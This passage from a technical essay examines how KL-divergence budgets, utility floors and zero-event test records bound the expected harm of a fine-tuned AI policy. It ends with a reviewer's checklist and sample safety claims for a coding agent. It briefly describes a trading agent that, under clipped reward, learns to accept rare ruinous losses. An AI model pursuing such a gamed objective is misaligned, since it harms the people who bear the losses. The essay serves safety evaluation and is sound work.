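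This holds however bad the real outcomes are, but the actual loss has a second part:

loss = loss of clipped utility + rise in the expected shortfall below the floor

An outcome's shortfall is F − u if its utility u is below the floor F, and zero otherwise. The bound does not limit how much the expected shortfall can rise.

In the catastrophe example with a KL budget of 0.01 nats, the cap on utility loss is 0.071 units with a floor of 0, 0.71 with a floor of −9 and 7.1 with a floor of −99. The worst policy within the budget loses about 1.6 units whichever floor is used, so a developer who picks the floor freely can get a cap well below or well above the actual worst-case loss. When utility is clipped at 0, a policy that reaches the catastrophe 0.16 per cent of the time loses only about 0.001 units of the clipped utility.

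### A trading agent that ignores ruin

Clipping is more harmful in training than in analysis because it changes what the policy learns. For example, Kwa and colleagues describe a trading agent that has no incentive to avoid huge losses once its reward is clipped.

Suppose one strategy earns a steady £1,000 a day. Another sells insurance against market crashes, which earns £2,000 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses £10 million on the remaining day. The second strategy loses about £8,000 a day on average. If the developer clips losses at £100,000, the second strategy's average becomes a profit of about £1,900 a day, and the agent learns to prefer it. The clipped average would be the same if the crash cost £10 billion.

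Clipping a proxy reward can still be sensible, even though it doesn't limit the harm. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward keeps the proxy score from growing without limit, and that researchers who train agents on Atari games clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 without ill effects.

A floor is justified when something outside the model enforces it. If the agent trades from a prepaid account and cannot borrow, its owner can lose no more than the balance. If it can borrow, limited liability may still cap the owner's loss, but the lender then bears the rest. A utility function that includes the lender's losses needs a lower floor.

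### The split guarantee

Instead of ignoring the shortfall, a developer can add it back as a separate term. Let r be the range of ordinary utilities, s the severity of the catastrophe (how far it lies below the worst ordinary outcome), and p and q its probabilities under the policy and the reference. Utility equals clipped utility, minus s whenever the catastrophe occurs. Averaging under both distributions and subtracting gives

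loss ≤ r × TV + s × (p − q)

With r = 1 and s = 999, this gives the earlier cap of about 1.6 units at 0.01 nats (0.07 for ordinary outcomes and 1.57 for the catastrophe), instead of the 70.7 from Pinsker's inequality.

The split also lets us support each term with separate evidence. Product tests can establish r, severity has to come from domain knowledge, and the limit on p can come from a KL budget, a chi-squared limit, a density-ratio cap or direct tests of the policy.

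The formula assumes that all catastrophes are equally bad. Suppose both policies cause some catastrophe once in a million times, but the reference's always has utility −999 and the new policy's always has −1,000,000. Then p − q is zero, although the new policy loses about 1 unit. If severities vary, the safe version uses the largest severity and does not subtract q:

loss ≤ r × TV + s × p

A developer can get a lower cap by dividing catastrophes into levels and limiting each level's probability separately. But leaving out the worst level can make the cap far too low. Suppose the outcome at −999 is the loss of a customer database, and the reference also has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the company's collapse, with utility −1,000,000. A budget of 0.01 nats lets the policy cause the collapse 0.08 per cent of the time, so including the collapse raises the cap from 1.6 units to about 800.

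### How many trials a small probability needs

The reference's probability of catastrophe, q, usually comes from a record in which no catastrophe occurred. The chance of n independent trials without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. This equals 5 per cent when q is about 3/n, so with 95 per cent confidence q is at most about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

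Ten thousand clean trials therefore support a limit of 0.03 per cent, and a limit of one in a million requires three million clean trials. Even three million trials may not be enough in practice, because if the true probability is exactly one in a million, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe during the test.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback point out in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard formula for confidence limits fails when the count is zero. It gives an estimate of zero with a margin of error of zero, which software may report as certainty. The rule of 3/n also requires independent trials. If a developer runs 100 prompts 100 times each and the catastrophe depends only on the prompt, there are only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3 per cent.

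Clean trials of the new policy are far more informative about it than clean trials of the reference. The table shows what different records establish about the new policy in the catastrophe example.

| Evidence | Highest probability of catastrophe under the policy | Catastrophe's share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean trials of the reference, 0.01 nats | 0.52% | 4.9 |
| 3 million clean trials of the reference, 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 1.6 |
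| 3 million clean trials of the reference, 0.0001 nats | 0.004% | 0.04 |
| 10,000 clean trials of the new policy | 0.03% | 0.3 |

With a budget of 0.01 nats, matching the last row by testing only the reference would take about 8 × 10^18 trials. The closeness argument does better with a budget of 0.0001 nats, but a model that solves 40 per cent of its tasks could then improve to at most 40.7 per cent.

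Direct tests rely on the tester recognising a catastrophe, which is difficult if the harm appears months later or nobody thought to look for it. A divergence measured on the model's text has the advantage of covering those outcomes too, provided that the environment responds to both models in the same way.

### Why a sample cannot replace the floor

A developer who estimates expected utility directly with a confidence interval, instead of choosing a floor, must still restrict the distribution in some way. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. If utility has no upper or lower limit, any method that gives valid 95 per cent intervals for every distribution with a finite mean will produce intervals that include any given number at least 95 per cent of the time.

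*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short proof that, when utility is unbounded, a valid 95 per cent interval for its mean must contain any given number at least 95 per cent of the time. Suppose that a system's mean utility is 0.7 and a developer tests it ten thousand times. A second system is identical except that, once in a hundred million times, it produces an outcome with utility −10 billion. Its mean is about −99, but the chance that ten thousand trials include the extra outcome is only one in ten thousand. A valid interval must contain −99 at least 95 per cent of the time for the second system. The two systems' results are almost always the same, so the interval must contain −99 at least 94.99 per cent of the time for the first system too. Making the extra outcome rarer and more extreme closes the remaining gap, and the same argument works for any other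 number.

*Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) explains that the result also covers tests that decide during sampling when to stop, so a different stopping rule doesn't help. It also explains that the variance is no easier to limit than the mean, which matters because the chi-squared bound needs the standard deviation. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) shows that a known limit on the variance makes useful intervals possible, but that limit has to come from outside the data.

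The more common solution is to assume a known range, as Romano and Wolf do in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*. The range then multiplies the sampling error, just as it multiplies TV. With R = 1000 and ten thousand trials, Hoeffding's inequality, the standard formula for bounded outcomes, gives a margin of 13.6 units either way.

A known floor on outcomes is enough to set a lower limit on expected utility. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that several tests are valid for outcomes with a known floor and no known upper limit. One of these tests checks whether the mean could be as low as some value by dividing each result's distance above the floor by that value's distance above the floor. If every ratio is above 1, the test multiplies the ratios and rejects the value at the 5 per cent level when the product reaches 20.

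If ten thousand results all equal 0.7 and the floor is −999, the test rejects every mean below 0.40. With the same results and a floor of −1,000,000, it rejects only means below about −299. To cap the loss, we also need an upper limit on the reference's expected utility, which requires us to know the highest possible utility.

### The measured divergence is an average too

Because KL divergence is an average, a few rare replies can dominate it. Kwa and colleagues' high-scoring token sequence has a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under Llama. If a policy wrote that sequence once in 100,000 replies, this would add 0.013 nats to its divergence from Llama, more than the whole budget of 0.01. A sample of ten thousand replies would have a 90 per cent chance of not including it.

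For a model that gives single replies, a developer can enforce a limit instead of estimating one. Before sending each reply, the system divides its probability under the policy by its probability under the reference. If this density ratio is above K, the system sends a fresh reply from the reference instead. No reply can then be more than K + 1 times as likely as under the reference, because the policy contributes at most K times the reference's probability and the replacements add at most that probability once more. With K = 100 and q at one in a million, the catastrophe adds at most 0.1 units to the loss. However, if the two models differ a lot, users often get the reference's replies.

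### Whether utility has limits in principle

Some decision theorists argue that utility must be bounded, which would make R finite without any evidence about the system. Leonard Savage, co-author of the 1956 theorem, published axioms for rational preference in 1954. He and Peter Fishburn later discovered that these axioms imply bounded utility (Wakker, 1993, *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*).

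*Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the result to two features of Savage's theory. It allows infinitely many separate events with positive probability, and it requires preferences over every gamble on them. If utility had no upper limit, one such gamble would be the St Petersburg game, which pays 2 units of utility with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on, and so has infinite expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes a variant, the Petrograd game, that pays one unit more in every case. The Petrograd game is clearly better, but its expected utility is also infinite, so expected utility cannot rank it higher.

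*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises Robert Aumann's more intuitive argument for bounded utility. If utility were unbounded, then however small the chance of winning, some prize would be good enough to justify giving up a long and happy life for that chance. This argument supports an upper limit on utility, whereas a safety guarantee mainly needs a lower limit.

Others think the axioms are at fault. Wakker blames the requirement that a person be able to compare all gambles, and extends Savage's theorem to unbounded utility by excluding gambles without a finite expected utility. *Utility need not be bounded* changes how the axioms treat infinite games, and *Decision theory unbound* (2024) defends unbounded utility in ethics. A comment on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* suggests unbounded utilities are acceptable if extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. A closeness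 guarantee requires that condition to hold for both the new policy and the reference, but a KL budget around a heavy-tailed reference does not ensure this.

A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because neither side provides a usable number. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran, 2014) repeats Nover and Hájek's objection that the theory requires some bound but gives no reason for any particular value. If R were 10¹², keeping the loss below 0.1 units by Pinsker's inequality would require a KL budget of 2 × 10⁻²⁶ nats. The split guarantee at 0.01 nats would still allow a loss of over a billion units if the catastrophe meant a loss of 10¹² units and had a one-in-a-million probability under the reference.

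The theory offers a way to ask people for the utility of a catastrophe. Its continuity axiom implies that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. A developer can therefore ask what risk of catastrophe would make a gamble on a perfect result no better than getting a worthless one for sure. If a perfect result has utility 1 and a worthless one has utility 0, an answer of one in a thousand gives the catastrophe a utility of −999, since 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 999 = 0. An answer of one in a million gives about −1,000,000. People may find it hard to distinguish such small risks, so it is worth calculating the guarantee for both.

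The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions a proposal to treat very small probabilities as zero when choosing between gambles. Doing so here is dangerous because setting q to zero in the two-outcome formula makes p zero as well. If q is really one in a million, a budget of 0.01 nats allows p to reach 0.16 per cent.

### A reviewer's checklist

A mistake that makes the cap too low can make the claim false, whereas one that makes it too high leaves the claim true but restricts training more than necessary. The table lists common mistakes and their usual effects.

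| What to check | Common mistake | Effect on the stated cap |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome space | Comparing single actions when harm builds up over a whole run | Too low |
| Direction of KL | Using KL(Q‖P) in the two-outcome formula for KL(P‖Q) | Too low; no effect on Pinsker's inequality |
| Length | Using a per-token figure for a whole episode | Too low, by a factor of 64 for 4,096 tokens under Pinsker's inequality |
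| Reference | Measuring distance from a recent copy of the model in training | Usually too low |
| Source of the range | Treating the worst outcome in testing as the worst possible | Too low |
| Probability of catastrophe | Entering zero because none has occurred | Too low |
| Tail assumption | Using the standard deviation from a test as σ | Usually too low |
| Definition of TV | Putting the L1 norm into R × TV | Too high, by a factor of two |

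Most of these mistakes lower the cap by replacing a quantity with one that is easier to measure but leaves something out. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a method for training language models as agents, uses a figure that is suitable for training but not for a safety claim. For each sampled token, the method compares only that token's probability with the combined probability of all others. It averages the results over the run and discards the run if the average is too high.

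This average is never higher than the average of the full KL divergences at the same positions. A high value therefore justifies discarding a run, but the full divergence can still be high when the value is low. For example, if we treat the coding assistant's three outcomes as tokens, the same calculation gives 0.021 nats on average, while the full divergence is 0.149 nats. *FlashREINFORCE* also measures distance from the version of the model that generated the run, which is not necessarily a trusted reference.

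A reviewer should also ask whether a safeguard changes the policy or only its training data. Li, Liu and colleagues point out that ignoring tokens whose probabilities have changed too much does not bring the two existing models closer together.

### One set of measurements, two claims

Suppose a developer has trained a coding agent that writes 4,096 tokens per task, with an average divergence of 0.0001 nats per token. A poor safety claim would be:

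> The new agent is within 0.0001 nats of our trusted model, so users can lose at most 0.7 per cent of its value.

This uses the per-token figure as if it applied to the whole task, gives no direction for the divergence, does not identify the trusted model and assumes a utility range of 1. The total is 0.41 nats. If the catastrophe has utility −999 and the reference causes it at most once in a million times, the split guarantee gives a cap of 43 units. A better claim also uses direct tests of the new agent:

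> We estimate KL(new agent‖original reference) at 0.41 nats per task, using a random sample of last month's tasks and the software that serves customers. Ordinary results score between 0 and 1. The worst outcome the agent's permissions allow is losing the customer database, which we score at −999. The new agent did not lose the database in 10,000 independent sandbox runs on similar tasks, so we are 95 per cent confident that it would do so at most 0.03 per cent of the time. If our divergence estimate is correct, the agent's expected utility is at most 0.75 units below the reference's. This bound does not cover tasks written by an attacker.

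The cap of 0.75 consists of 0.45 for ordinary results and 0.3 for the database. It is still high, since the whole ordinary range is 1. The developer could reduce the 0.45 by scoring ordinary results directly, because ten thousand scored runs of each model would measure the difference between their averages to within about 0.03. Reducing the 0.3 to 0.03 would take 100,000 clean runs of the new agent, or a change to its permissions that makes deleting the database impossible.
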